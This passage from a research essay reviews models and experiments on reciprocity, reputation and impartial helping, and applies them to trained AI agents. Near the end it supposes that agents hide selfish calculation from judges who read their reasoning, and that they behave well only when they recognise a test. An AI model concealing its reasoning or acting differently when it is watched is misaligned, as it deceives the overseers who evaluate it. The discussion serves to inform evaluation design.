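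*One-shot reciprocity under error management is unbiased and fragile* (Zimmermann and Efferson, 2017) argued that this generosity doesn't require a biased mind. The calculation above supports them, because an agent that had accurate beliefs and cared only about its own payoff would also help. It would stop once the odds changed. By "fragile" they mean that the help doesn't reliably evolve if agents can adjust their behavior as they learn how long a relationship will last. Delton and colleagues' agents had to commit at the start to either tit-for-tat or permanent refusal.

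Matthew Zefferman raised a different objection in 2014, after cooperation in single meetings failed to evolve in two of his four simulations. Delton and Krasnow (2014) replied in *An independent replication that the evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty* that the best first move in those two simulations was to refuse to cooperate, even in a relationship certain to last. Agents therefore lost nothing by mistaking a long relationship for a single meeting. Delton and Krasnow acknowledged that their model assumes reciprocity already exists and doesn't explain how it began.

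Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) have since challenged that assumption in *Super-additive cooperation*. They simulated repeated games in which players could give any amount and respond to any amount. Cooperation lasted when only simple strategies were possible. When the researchers also allowed strategies that give more than an uncooperative partner but less than a cooperative one, cooperative strategies still spread at first but never lasted. Extending the games from 100 to 1,000 interactions made almost no difference. Adding competition between groups could restore cooperation, but only within each group.

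These results weaken the case that human generosity evolved from repeated meetings alone. They matter less for trained agents, because a designer can choose training partners and rules that reward long relationships.

### When thinking has a price

Adam Bear and David Rand's 2016 model includes a payoff penalty for checking what kind of encounter an agent is in. *Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition* (Bear, Kagan and Rand, 2017) describes and extends the model. A share p of encounters have future consequences that can make cooperation advantageous, and the rest have none. An agent can act on intuition, which carries no penalty but treats all encounters alike, or deliberate, which reveals the kind of encounter but incurs the penalty. The penalty varies randomly between 0 and d, and the agent deliberates only when it is below a limit, T.

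Two strategies can be stable in the basic version of the model. In the first, agents always refuse and never deliberate. In the second, they help by intuition, deliberate when that takes little enough effort, and refuse if they find that the encounter has no consequences. The second strategy is stable when p exceeds c/b, and the most effort these agents will spend deliberating, T, is c(1 − p), as derived above. Deliberating never makes them more helpful, because it can only reveal when refusing is safe.

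In Bear and colleagues' example, where b = 4, c = 1 and d = 1, the agent is more likely to help without reward when helping is usually rewarded. If 80 percent of encounters have consequences, T is 0.2, so the agent deliberates a fifth of the time and helps in 80 percent of unrewarded encounters. If only 40 percent have consequences, T is 0.6 and it helps in 40 percent of unrewarded encounters.

Unreliable deliberation strengthens the habit. If deliberation is right 90 percent of the time, the formula for imperfect checks reaches zero at p = 0.75 in this example. Above that point, agents help in every encounter without deliberating. Bear and colleagues also let intuition distinguish the two kinds of encounter fairly well, with no payoff penalty. When p was high enough, selection still favored agents that ignored this information and always helped by intuition.

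The model's prediction of kind intuition and selfish reflection depends on how the cost of deliberation varies. Bear and Rand assumed that every cost between 0 and d was equally likely. In *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation*, Jagau and van Veelen (2017) showed that other distributions can favor agents that refuse by intuition and deliberate to find out when helping benefits them. These agents have no habit of helping that could spread. A summary of an earlier talk, in Tinbergen Institute's *PhD Lunch Seminars Amsterdam* (2016), gives the normal distribution as an example of such a distribution. The talk also covered equilibria in which players don't deliberate but wait to see whether the relationship continues.

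### Private acts that may come to light

Sometimes help that looks like a habit is still rewarded. In *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions*, Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak (2015) studied donors who can always tell whether they are acting in public or in private. Everyone learns of a public act, while a private act becomes known only with probability v. Honest donors help good recipients in both settings, while hypocritical donors help them in public but refuse everyone in private.

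Let u be the share of encounters that are public. The chance that any given act becomes known is then k = u + (1 − u)v. A donor who refuses a good recipient in private loses its good reputation with probability v. It then goes without help until people learn of a good act, which takes 1/k rounds on average. The refusal therefore costs vb/k, so honesty is stable when

vb/k > c.

With b = 5, c = 1 and half of all encounters public, donors do better by helping in private if more than one in nine private acts becomes known. If 80 percent of encounters are public, the threshold rises to one in six, because a donor caught not helping can repair its reputation sooner.

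Ohtsuki and colleagues considered 256 social norms. Hypocrisy can be stable under 48 of them, this form of honesty under 9, and refusing everyone under all 256. The researchers also offer a "cynical interpretation" of honesty, in which honest donors help in private because doing so benefits them on average.

The unobserved-act test can therefore rule out reputation as a motive only if private acts have no chance of becoming known. If one in five becomes known, a donor who helps may be protecting its reputation, even if it knows that each act will probably stay secret.

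### Experiments with people

The most direct experiments first reward people for cooperating and then remove the reward. In *Habits of Virtue* (2016), Alexander Peysakhovich and David Rand had some participants play prisoner's dilemmas that usually lasted many rounds, so that cooperating could benefit them. Others played games that usually ended after the first round. All of them then played games in which they met each partner only once. Participants who had played the long games were more generous in these.

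The long games in this result may have created a habit of cooperating, or they may have taught participants to expect cooperation from others. *From Good Institutions to Generous Citizens* (2017), by Michael Stagnaro, Antonio Arechar and Rand, helps to distinguish these explanations. In this study, the incentive to cooperate came from a central authority that punished people who contributed too little to their group. Participants who had played under this authority later gave more money to a stranger who could do nothing in return, so expecting cooperation from the stranger can't explain the gift. But they were no more willing to punish selfishness in others.

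Both experiments measured generosity soon after the rewarded games. They show that a habit can spread to a new situation, but not how long it lasts once people find that it is no longer rewarded.

Other experiments test whether deliberation reduces generosity. If people help by habit and refuse when they deliberate, making them decide quickly should increase cooperation, but only where refusing always pays more. According to Bear and colleagues, a meta-analysis of 67 experiments found that deliberation reduced cooperation where refusing always paid more and had no effect where cooperating could pay.

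A large replication the following year cast doubt on the evidence from time pressure. Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, combined 21 repetitions of a 2012 experiment in which participants had to decide how much to contribute, either quickly or after a delay. Contributions were 0.4 percentage points lower under time pressure, whereas they had been 8.6 points higher in the original data.

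In the replication, participants who met the time limits contributed 10.4 points more under time pressure. But about two thirds of those assigned to time pressure missed the limit and were left out of this comparison. If people who decide quickly are also more generous, leaving out the slow ones would produce a difference even if time pressure had no effect.

*Is intuition really cooperative?* (2018) reports that improved tests supported the original hypothesis, while *Rethinking spontaneous giving* found that extreme time pressure made people more selfish. The second paper suggests that people apply a habit to an unfamiliar situation only if they have enough time to notice that it resembles a familiar one.

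*The role of trust in the social heuristics hypothesis* (2019) describes another explanation for the mixed results. People's intuitions reflect what has benefited them in the past, so those who have done better by refusing to cooperate will refuse when they decide quickly. This is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute unless researchers measure people's past experience or create it. The experiments that first trained people to cooperate are therefore better evidence of a learned habit than those that only hurried them.

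### Habit, expectation and concern

Even a lasting habit of helping may involve no concern for others. Myrseth and Wollbrant, in *Models inconsistent with altruism cannot explain the evolution of human cooperation*, object that Bear and Rand's model explains only help that spills over from self-interest. In their view, real altruists couldn't survive in the model because they would help even after finding that helping brought no return, and so would earn less than agents that sometimes refused.

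This is a fair criticism of what the model explains, but the model also reveals little about motives. O'Connor (2019) points out in *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* that selection acts on behavior, so any psychological trait that produces the successful behavior might be enough. An agent could help by habit because it follows a fixed rule, because it always expects some return, or because it has come to value other people's welfare. Delton and colleagues suggest that evolution may have given people motives to be generous even when they see no possible gain.

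The welfare weight makes the difference easier to see. Let π be the chance of a return as the agent estimates it, and w its weight on the recipient's benefit. It then gives when πb + wb is larger than c, or

π + w > c/b.

An agent with w = 0 that expects a return 30 percent of the time gives in the same cases as one with w = 0.3 that expects nothing. Their behavior differs only once both are convinced that π is zero. At b/c = 5, the first then stops giving and the second continues. An agent with a fixed rule would also continue, which is another reason to vary b and c in the tests.

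Participants who are told that nobody will repay them may not believe it. Delton and colleagues note that people often remain generous after hearing that their choices are anonymous, but give less when the procedure makes the anonymity obvious. At least some of their generosity therefore seems to come from expecting a possible return.

### Which habits would survive in a trained agent

Applying these findings to artificial agents is an inference, because the models describe evolution and the experiments tested people. Still, a simple Q-learning agent with b = 5, c = 1 and p = 0.6 shows how such a habit could form. If the agent's observations don't show whether an act is public, it keeps a single estimate of the value of helping, which settles around 0.6 × 5 − 1 = 2. Refusing is worth 0, so the agent learns to help in private too.

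Now add an input that marks private acts. The agent then has separate estimates of about 4 in public and −1 in private, and learns to refuse in private. The habit would therefore depend on what the agent can't observe. Besides whether an act is public, its observations might leave out:

- whether the pair will meet again
- whether the recipient will ever be a donor
- how many rounds remain
- whether observers keep track of how members treat outsiders

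Even an agent that can tell rewarded encounters from unrewarded ones might not learn to act on the difference if unrewarded encounters are rare, just as agents may never learn to refuse bad recipients who are rare. A neural network applies much of what it learns in one situation to similar ones, so it could easily keep treating both kinds of encounter alike. Helping would spread most readily to unrewarded encounters when they are rare in training and look like rewarded ones.

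Greater capability would tend to weaken the habit, because a more capable agent can usually check more easily and accurately whether help will be returned. In Bear and Rand's model with p = 0.8 and c = 1, the agent deliberates if doing so lowers its payoff by no more than 0.2. The table shows how often it would help without a return as the payoff lost to deliberation fell.

| Highest cost of deliberating (d) | Help in encounters that bring no return |
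|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 50% |
| 0.2 or less | 0% |

Accuracy has a similar effect. In Delton and colleagues' simulations, better cues made little difference, accounting for about 1 percent of the variation in cooperation. But even with the best cues, whose average values for single and repeated meetings were three standard deviations apart, an agent that believed it was in a single meeting had a 7 percent chance of being wrong. With a gap of four standard deviations, that chance would fall to 2.3 percent. Helping in ten-round relationships is worthwhile only if the chance of error is above 5.6 percent, so it would stop being worthwhile there. It would still be worthwhile in relationships of 100 rounds, where the threshold is only about 0.5 percent.

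A more capable agent might also realize that it has less privacy than it seems to. Many AI systems keep records of what they do, and someone may read those records later. If enough private acts are discovered, a selfish agent has good reason to behave honestly. Greater capability therefore weakens the habit of helping only where the agent can refuse without consequences. It should not make an impartial agent less helpful, even one that is certain its choice will never affect how others treat it.

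The reasoning models that almost never gave anything in Zhu and colleagues' unrewarded games fit this prediction, but they differ from the chat models in more than how long they think.

Further training could remove the habit quickly. Suppose the agent with an estimate of 2 for helping moves to a setting where gifts never bring a return, so each gift yields −1. If each gift moves the agent's estimate a tenth of the way toward −1, refusing looks better after 11 gifts. The habit would last longer if the agent stopped learning, or if it kept meeting enough rewarded encounters that it couldn't tell apart from unrewarded ones.

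Brown and Young's agents kept values from an early stage of training after those values stopped bringing rewards. But training puts more pressure on a habit of giving than on such values, because each act of giving lowers the agent's reward.

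## What observers reward in a helper

A habit of giving would last longer if observers rewarded the habit itself and not only the gifts. People seem to care how someone decides to help. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) gives the example of colleagues asked to proofread a paper. One agrees immediately, and another first asks how many pages it has. Both may read it, but the second might have refused a longer paper.

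In the models of habit described above, agents helped without checking because checking took effort or was often wrong. In Hoffman and colleagues' model, checking takes no effort and is always accurate, but an agent can still do better by not checking, because others then trust it more.

### The envelope game

The game has a helper and a partner, and each round has four steps:

1. Chance sets the helper's temptation, which is the payoff the helper would get by letting the partner down. It is usually low and occasionally high, and a sealed envelope contains the amount.
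2. The helper chooses whether to look inside the envelope.
3. The helper cooperates or defects.
4. The partner, who has seen both choices, ends the relationship or continues it. If the partner continues, another round follows with probability δ.

A helper who cooperates receives a, and one who defects receives L if the temptation is low or H if it is high, which happens with probability h. Suppose a = 1, L = 2, H = 12, h = 0.1 and δ = 0.8. The partner gains 1 when the helper cooperates and loses 15 when the helper defects. A helper who defects only when the temptation is high therefore leaves the partner with 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 15 = −0.6 per round on average, so the partner would be better off alone.

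Lasting cooperation is worth a/(1 − δ) to the helper, or 5 in the example. Suppose the partner leaves anyone who looks. A helper who looks has only this round left and might as well defect, so the alternative to cooperating is worth the average temptation. Cooperating without looking is an equilibrium when

a/(1 − δ) ≥ (1 − h)L + hH.

The right-hand side is 3, so the condition holds. If the partner instead tolerates looking and leaves only after a defection, the helper can wait for an envelope with 12 in it. Cooperation then requires a/(1 − δ) to be at least H. This condition fails because 5 is less than 12. The table shows the helper's total payoff for each strategy.

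| Helper's strategy | Partner leaves if the helper looks | Partner leaves if the helper defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate without looking | 5 | 5 |
| Look, and always cooperate | 1 | 5 |
| Look, and cooperate only if the temptation is low | 2.1 | 7.5 |
| Always defect | 3 | 3 |

With these payoffs, cooperating without looking is an equilibrium as long as high temptations make up no more than 30 percent of rounds. Below about 6 percent, the partner gains on average even from a helper who gives in to high temptations, so the partner has no reason to care whether the helper looks.

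Hoffman and colleagues show why a partner might leave someone who looked and then cooperated. If there is even a small chance that the helper will look, the partner benefits from taking looking into account. They also simulated populations in which strategies spread according to their payoffs, a process that can represent reinforcement learning as well as evolution. Some populations settled on cooperating without looking. Others ended with a mixture of helpers who looked and helpers who didn't, or with everyone defecting, which is always an equilibrium. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) argues similarly that not looking makes someone a more attractive partner when people interact only once.

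In another version of the game, a helper who looks also learns how likely the relationship is to continue. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that people may have learned not to consider who is watching, so that others can rely on them even when nobody is watching. In the unobserved-act test, an agent with this disposition would give. Making checking easier wouldn't weaken the disposition, as long as observers could still tell whether the agent had checked.

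Hoffman and colleagues conclude that authentic altruism is possible because people who attend only to others' benefit earn enough trust to offset their sacrifices. But ignoring one's own sacrifices differs from weighing everyone's welfare equally. In the example, defecting at a high temptation gains the helper 11 and lowers the partner's payoff by 16, so an agent would cooperate whatever the envelope contained if it gave the partner's welfare more than about 0.69 times the weight of its own.

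If the high temptation is raised to 30, defecting gains the helper 29 while the partner still loses 16, so their combined payoff rises by 13. That is more than the 8 in expected future payoffs that the two lose if the relationship ends, so an impartial agent that knew the temptation was high would defect. But it would have to look to find out, and its partner leaves anyone who looks. Cooperating without looking is still an equilibrium, because the average temptation is 4.8. Observers can therefore favor a helper who ignores what it gives up by helping over one who weighs that impartially against its partner's interests.

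### Experiments on uncalculating help

*Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments that tested the idea. In one, participants chose whether to find out the exact cost of cooperating before deciding whether to cooperate. In the other, the researchers measured how long participants spent considering the cost. In both, people were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could see how they made the decision. Observers trusted uncalculating cooperators more, and these cooperators were in fact more trustworthy.

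*Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers* (Engeler and Raihani, 2024) repeated the first design with 1,306 pairs of British participants. The first player in each pair learned that someone had entrusted 10 pence to a partner and got nothing back. This player also had 10 pence and could use it to give the victim 15 pence. Helping would cost between 0 and 10 pence, and the player could check the exact amount before deciding.

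The second player then decided how much of another 10 pence to entrust to the first. The experimenters tripled that sum, and the first player chose what share to return. In half the pairs, the second player could consider whether the first had checked the cost.

Engeler and Raihani again found that not checking was a sign of trustworthiness, but they found mixed evidence that observers trusted uncalculating helpers more. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) repeated 26 online experiments and confirmed 14 of the original results. The result they chose from Jordan and colleagues did not replicate, even with 1,826 participants compared with the original 735. They tested only one result per paper, so the failure doesn't refute Jordan and colleagues' other findings.

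If observers don't reliably prefer people who help without first weighing their own interests, helpers gain nothing by refusing to weigh them, however trustworthy those who refuse may be.

Another of Engeler and Raihani's experiments comes closer to testing whether observers value impartial concern. Participants knew that helping cost 5 pence, but not whether the victim would receive 1 penny, 30 pence or something in between. An impartial agent would want to check the amount first, since helping wastes money if the victim gets less than 5 pence.

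In the original design, by contrast, the victim always gained more than the helper gave up, so an impartial agent had no need to check. Hoffman and colleagues believe that people make this distinction, at least for politicians, and want them to weigh burdens on the public but not burdens on themselves. Engeler and Raihani expected observers to distrust helpers who checked the benefit. Their results were mixed, and checking affected trust in people who refused to help more than trust in those who helped.

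### Concern that is hard to fake

The economist Robert Frank made an earlier argument for rewarding people's dispositions in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). Emotions such as love and sympathy lead people to keep commitments that they could profitably break. If these emotions show in ways that are hard to fake, others can recognize the people who feel them and choose those people as partners. A person who really cares then passes up some chances to cheat but gains partners that a selfish person can't attract.

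A simple calculation shows how well observers need to judge. Let V be the value of being chosen as a partner, C the payoff that a caring person gives up by helping when it brings no return, and y the chance that an observer correctly tells caring people from pretenders. Observers choose a caring person with probability y and a pretender with probability 1 − y, so real concern pays when

(2y − 1)V > C.

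If V = 4 and C = 1, caring leaves a person better off only if observers are right more than 62.5 percent of the time. If observers do no better than chance, a caring person loses C and gains nothing.

Some evidence suggests that people show honest signs of their intentions. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (Milinski, 2016) describes trust games in which people who had decided to return money usually gave a "Duchenne smile", which is thought to be hard to fake, but only when the stakes were high.

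Pretenders are the main difficulty for Frank's argument. Anyone who learns to imitate the signs of concern gets the partners without giving anything up, so imitation spreads. *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* reports that casual conversation did not reveal who would defect. Hoffman and colleagues also mention the objection that someone could sincerely love a partner today and still leave tomorrow.

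They regard their own model as more realistic because it requires only that nobody can look while appearing not to. People who deliberate ask questions, take longer to answer and have wider pupils. An artificial agent may give no such signs, because it can compare costs and benefits in a fraction of a second. An observer who sees only its answer can't tell whether it looked.

### Public gifts to charity

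Observers sometimes reward help given to people far outside their own social circle. Milinski describes a 2002 experiment by his team in which groups of six played a donation game under pseudonyms. A player could give up 2.50 German marks so that another player received 4. After each decision, the player could also give up 2.50 marks so that UNICEF, the United Nations children's fund, received 4. The researchers sent the donated money to UNICEF.

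Players who gave to UNICEF in public received more help from their group in the next round. Players in separate control groups, who knew that nobody would learn of their donations, gave much less.

With these amounts, and if a mark is worth the same to everyone, donating privately is worthwhile only for someone with a welfare weight above 0.625 toward the people UNICEF helps. Someone with a weight of zero can still gain from donating publicly if it brings enough extra help from group members, and a single additional gift of 4 marks would cover the cost.

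Comparing separate groups doesn't show whether the same person would behave differently when their reputation is at stake. A 2004 experiment by Milinski and two colleagues tested this by giving each participant two names. Participants used the first name both when contributing to a common pool and in a game where others could reward them, so contributions under that name affected their reputation. They used the second name only for some of their contributions to the pool. They cooperated much more under the first name.

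Rewarding donors can make sense for selfish observers. According to the review *(Mis)perceiving cooperativeness*, people trust charity donors more and choose them more often as partners, and in many cases these donors are more cooperative.

Reputation can therefore lead donors to help recipients who will never repay them, for example when a norm rewards helping people who can't give. But this help depends on the group's approval. Donors give less when no one is watching, which suggests that many would stop helping without that approval.

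### The social cost of impartiality

A gift to UNICEF cost the donor money but didn't cost the group anything. Impartial concern becomes less popular when it conflicts with a duty to someone close. *The costs of being consequentialist* (Everett, Faber and colleagues, 2018) found that people preferred a partial person to an impartial one as a friend or spouse, but not as a political leader.

In *The Effect of Impartial Beneficence on Bystander Cooperation Behavior*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how a partner's impartiality affects cooperation, in three experiments with 1,378 participants on a Chinese research platform. Participants read about a firefighter who can save only one person from a burning building, either his mother or a peace negotiator whose work could save many lives. They then learned what their partner in a game thought the firefighter should do. The partial partner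 thought he should save his mother because he has a duty to her, while the impartial partner thought he should save the negotiator because more people would live.

In the first experiment, participants decided how many of 100 tokens to contribute to a pool shared by four players, including this partner. In the other two, they decided how many of 10 tokens to entrust to the partner alone. The table compares the average number of tokens they gave with the average they had given before they knew anything about the partner.

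| Experiment | Partial partner: before → after | Impartial partner: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Shared pool, out of 100 | 53.8 → 55.8 | 54.5 → 51.5 |
| Trust game, out of 10 | 5.7 → 6.1 | 5.8 → 4.4 |
| Second trust game, out of 10 | 6.2 → 6.6 | 6.4 → 5.3 |

Most of the difference came from participants giving less to impartial partners rather than more to partial ones. In the first trust game, participants rated the impartial partner's warmth at 3.8 out of 7 and the partial partner's at 5.5, but considered the two about equally competent. Xu and colleagues attribute much of the drop in cooperation to the impartial partner's lower perceived warmth.

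In the last experiment, the penalty came from participants who scored low on a questionnaire about impartial concern. Those who scored high did not significantly penalize the impartial partner, and they considered that partner more competent.

The firefighter's choice is an extreme case, and participants were reacting to an opinion about letting someone's mother die. They might mind much less if a partner divided a small sum equally between a friend and a stranger.

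A purely selfish participant should arguably have preferred the impartial partner. The participants were strangers to their partners, and someone who counts everyone equally should treat a stranger better than someone who puts family first would. The preference for the other partner may arise because people judge strangers as they would judge potential friends. *Cooperating to show that you care* argues that costly help can show how much the helper values a particular recipient. If Ann would make the same sacrifice for anybody, Ben can't learn from her help whether she values him especially. He may therefore prefer a friend who would give more to him than to others. An agent with a weight of 1 for everyone would do that only if Ben gained more from the help.

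### Why doing more good earns little extra credit

Observers may approve of a gift without caring how much good it does. Burum, Nowak and Hoffman (2020) argue in *An evolutionary explanation for ineffective altruism* that social rewards depend on acts that are clearly defined and easy to observe. Observers can easily see whether somebody gave, but they usually can't easily see how much the gift achieved. In the experiments, people who rewarded donors paid little attention to effectiveness. Donors paid more attention to it when helping themselves or their families than when giving to charity.

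The model of rigid and flexible norms by Lie-Panis and colleagues has the same gap. In their main example, contributing to a joint effort normally lowers the contributor's payoff by 0.5 and produces a public benefit of 0.75. Being trusted afterward is worth 2. Under the rigid norm, which accepts no excuses, a person contributes if they value a payoff in the next round at least a quarter as much as the same payoff now. This condition doesn't include the public benefit, so people would contribute just as readily if the benefit were 0.6 or 1.5.

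The example also includes people in hardship, for whom contributing costs 2. Under the rigid norm, those who value next round's payoff at least two thirds as much as today's contribute anyway. Each of these contributions lowers total welfare by 1.25 but earns trust, because it shows that the contributor is patient and therefore likely to return favors later. An impartial agent that considered only the costs and benefits of the joint effort would refuse to contribute and would lose that trust.

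### When people or machines judge AI agents

None of these experiments tested how people judge AI agents, but the incentives should work similarly. An AI agent that depends on approval learns to do what its judges value and can see. If users rate an assistant partly on its warmth, an assistant that gives a stranger's interests the same weight as the user's may get lower ratings. The preference Everett and colleagues found suggests that this penalty could be smaller for an agent that allocates hospital appointments than for a personal companion.

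Developers can choose who judges an agent. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that raters who value impartiality would penalize it less. When artificial agents judge each other, as in several of the systems described earlier, a developer could supply records of how much each recipient gained and reward agents for the benefit they produced. Observers would then reward effectiveness, which people rarely do.

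Judges could also be more flexible if they could read an agent's reasoning. In Lie-Panis and colleagues' model, the flexible norm can fail because partners sometimes accept false excuses. If partners could see who was really in hardship, they would excuse only those people, and in the earlier example enough of them would return the favor for the norm to work. Judges who read an agent's reasoning could also tell whether it was checking its own costs or the recipient's benefit.

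However, an agent's written reasoning is not a complete record of how it decides. If judges reward reasoning that contains no selfish calculation, training favors agents that don't write the calculation down, whether or not it still affects what they do. Such agents resemble the pretenders in Frank's argument.

Giving judges a copy of the agent would change more, because they could run it with 12 in the envelope, or offer it a chance to give in private, and see what it does. In the envelope game, the partner could reject in advance any helper whose policy is to defect when the temptation is high, so it would no longer need to leave helpers that look in the envelope. Helpers could then look, and judges could approve of an agent that defects only when doing so benefits others more than it harms the partner.

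Private acts would also affect reputation if judges could predict them from the copy. A developer who wanted only a good reputation for its agent would then have a selfish reason to build one that gives in private. The agent would pass the unobserved-act test, but it might still ignore outsiders if the judges never tested how it treats them.

Such tests are most reliable when the agent can't recognize them, because an agent that could tell a test from a real private choice could give every time it was tested and still refuse when the choice was real. Even with the code, judges can't easily read a large neural network's policy, so they would depend mainly on the situations they thought to try.

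## Why reputation-based help often stops at the group boundary

If the people who judge an agent never check how it treats outsiders, they give it no reason to treat outsiders well. In a population divided into groups, this can happen without anyone intending it. People hear more about members of their own group than about outsiders, and they often judge outsiders by their group. A donor who refuses to help an outsider may also keep their standing in their own group, because its members don't count such refusals against them.

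Under these conditions, a selfish donor helps only its own group. But selfish donors can learn to help outsiders if news about individuals passes between groups or if their own group disapproves when they refuse. The examples again use b = 5 and c = 1 unless otherwise stated.

### A model of group reputation

*Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation* (Masuda, 2012) models a population of many very large groups. Members of a group know each other's personal reputations, but they judge everyone in another group by a single reputation for that group. Psychologists call this tendency outgroup homogeneity.

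Suppose Ann belongs to the Blue group and Gus to the Gold group. When Ann helps or refuses Gus, other Blues update her personal reputation. Observers in other groups don't keep track of Ann, so they update their opinion of the Blues. If the Blues are a very large group, Ann has almost no influence on that opinion, so she can't earn better treatment from outsiders by helping them.

Her standing among the Blues does matter to her. Let r be the share of encounters that take place within a group. A good reputation brings Ann b whenever she is a recipient and the donor is another Blue, so it is worth rb on average. If she is selfish, she does what the Blues approve of when

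rb > c.

This is the earlier condition on how often donors must know a reputation, with r in place of q. If half of all encounters are within the group, a good reputation is worth 2.5.

How Ann treats Gus therefore depends on the other Blues. Suppose the Golds have a good reputation. If the Blues disapprove of refusing a Gold, Ann saves 1 by refusing but loses 2.5, so she helps. If they don't mind, she saves 1 and loses nothing, so she refuses. Under some stable norms, they disapprove of helping him, and Ann would lose 3.5 if she did. An impartial agent would help Gus even then. He gains 5, the agent loses 3.5, and the Blues who later refuse to help the agent save 0.5 on average, so the total rises by 2.

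Masuda allowed a different assessment rule for each of three judgments:

- how members judge a donor who meets another member
- how members judge a donor who meets an outsider
- how outsiders judge the donor's group after such a meeting

With 16 possible rules for each judgment and 16 action rules, there are 65,536 combinations. Masuda looked for combinations in which members always help each other and neither a single deviating player nor a deviating group can invade. Masuda found 270, not counting duplicates that only swap the meanings of "good" and "bad".

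| Outcome | Stable combinations | Help for outsiders | Average payoff every two rounds if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 18 | always | 4 |
| Partial favoritism | 12 | half the time | 3 |
| Perfect favoritism | 240 | never | 2 |

Most of the stable combinations exclude outsiders, although everyone in this example would earn twice as much under full cooperation. The counts don't show how likely each outcome is, because Masuda didn't model how a population arrives at a norm.

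No set of assessment rules supports both full cooperation and favoritism, so donors persuaded to help outsiders won't keep doing so unless observers also change how they judge. Masuda found that if observers use the same rule for all three judgments, only full cooperation is stable, and only when that rule is standing or stern judging. If they use a separate rule for encounters with outsiders, perfect favoritism can be stable.

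### When news stays inside the group

Favoritism can also arise when nobody applies a double standard. *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity* (2012) describes a model in which members share reputations within their group but not with other groups. Donors help anyone they consider good, yet they help their own group more, especially under stern judging.

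*Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin, 2022) models groups that each form a shared opinion of everyone in the population, including outsiders. With two groups of equal size, stern judging and error rates of 2 percent, members consider 97 percent of their own group good but only 47 percent of the other group. Disagreements spread between the groups as they do between private observers.

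Simple standing makes a good opinion easier to keep, and the figures are 96 and 90 percent, so this more forgiving norm leaves much less favoritism. When b is twice c, dividing one group into two lowers cooperation under stern judging from 93 to 71 percent, and defectors can invade if there are enough groups. They can't invade under simple standing, regardless of the number of groups.

People can avoid these disagreements by dealing mainly with their own group. Kessinger and colleagues found that wherever group membership affects payoffs, a player who deals less with outsiders can invade a population that deals with them more, unless encounters with outsiders bring larger benefits.

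In another version of the model, players can move to whichever group earns more. The two groups may use different norms. When they are equally large, group 1 grows if

(b − c)(g₁₁ − g₂₂) + (b + c)(g₁₂ − g₂₁) > 0,

where g₁₂ is the share of group 1 that group 2 considers good, and the other terms follow the same pattern. The left part compares what the groups gain from help among their own members. The right part compares how much help each receives from the other.

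Suppose group 1 uses stern judging and group 2 uses simple standing. Each considers 96 percent of its own members good, so the left part is zero. But group 2 considers 83 percent of group 1 good, while group 1 considers 75 percent of group 2 good. The right part is 6 × 0.08 = 0.48, so group 1 grows, only because it helps group 2 less than group 2 helps it.

Because of this advantage, the stern judges can take over even if they start as a minority, provided it isn't too small. Once everyone has joined them, news reaches the whole population and the group boundary disappears. If the groups couldn't merge, the same advantage would keep rewarding the less generous one. The result also depends on members sharing their opinions. When everyone judges privately, stern judging does poorly and simple standing usually wins.

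### Judging people by their group

Keeping track of individuals takes effort, so donors may rely on a stereotype instead. *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* (Kawakatsu, Michel-Mata and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which observers judge one randomly chosen member of a group and apply that judgment to the whole group. Donors can use this stereotype without losing any payoff, or give up a small amount to learn the recipient's own reputation.

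Donors who rely on stereotypes cooperate more when everyone shares the same stereotypes but people disagree about individuals, because the donors agree more often on whom to help. But stereotypes also weaken the reason to earn a good reputation. In a group of 100, each member has a 1 percent chance of being the one whom observers judge. The effect on reputation then raises a donor's expected payoff by about 0.05, while the act of helping lowers it by 1, so a selfish donor refuses. Under stern judging, Kawakatsu and colleagues found that defectors can always invade a population that uses only stereotypes.

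Donors can also keep stereotyping when checking individuals loses them less payoff. In one setting with b = 3 and c = 1, donors kept using stereotypes about 85 percent of the time as the payoff lost per check fell to 0.35, and they stopped altogether when it fell any further. If the loss is large enough, donors who stereotype replace those who check, and defectors then replace the stereotypers.

People may treat their close circle according to experience and everyone else according to a stereotype, as *Group reciprocity and the evolution of stereotyping* assumes. In that model, people can become pessimistic about whether outsiders will cooperate.

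### Contact that lets reciprocity cross the boundary

The opposite result comes from Gross, Méder and colleagues (2023), in *The evolution of universal cooperation*, who tested what happens when people regularly meet members of another group. They divided 336 participants into 42 sets of eight, each made up of two groups of four. Every set played 20 rounds, and each round had two stages:

1. Participants received one unit of money and could keep it, put it in their group's pool or put it in a public pool. The experimenters doubled the group's pool and divided it among its four members. They tripled the public pool and divided it among all eight participants.
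2. Participants received another unit and could keep it or give it up so that an assigned partner received three. They saw the partner's group and what the partner had done in the first stage. From the second round on, they also saw whether the partner had helped someone in the previous round.

The recipient could never be the donor's helper in the same round, and participants couldn't recognize each other from one round to the next. Partners always came from the same group in half the sets and were equally likely to come from either group in the rest.

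| | Partners from own group only | Partners from both groups |
|---|---|---|
| Contributed to the public pool | 52% | 73% |
| Contributed to their group's pool | 37% | 20% |

These are estimates from a statistical model of the choices. Contact changed whom participants rewarded, but not how often they kept their money. When partners came only from their own group, participants were equally likely to help contributors to either pool, but when partners came from both groups, they were more likely to help contributors to the public pool.

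Even when all their partners came from their own group, 52 percent of participants contributed to the public pool, which contact can't explain. Each unit contributed to this pool returned 0.375 to the contributor and gave the other seven participants 2.625 in total. Someone who valued each other participant's welfare at more than about 0.24 times their own would therefore contribute even without getting help in return. Someone who cared only about their own group would always prefer the group's pool. Gross and colleagues found that participants with more prosocial preferences contributed more to the public pool in both conditions, but not more to their group's pool. Some of this cooperation therefore seems to reflect concern that extended to the other group, and contact added about 21 percentage points.

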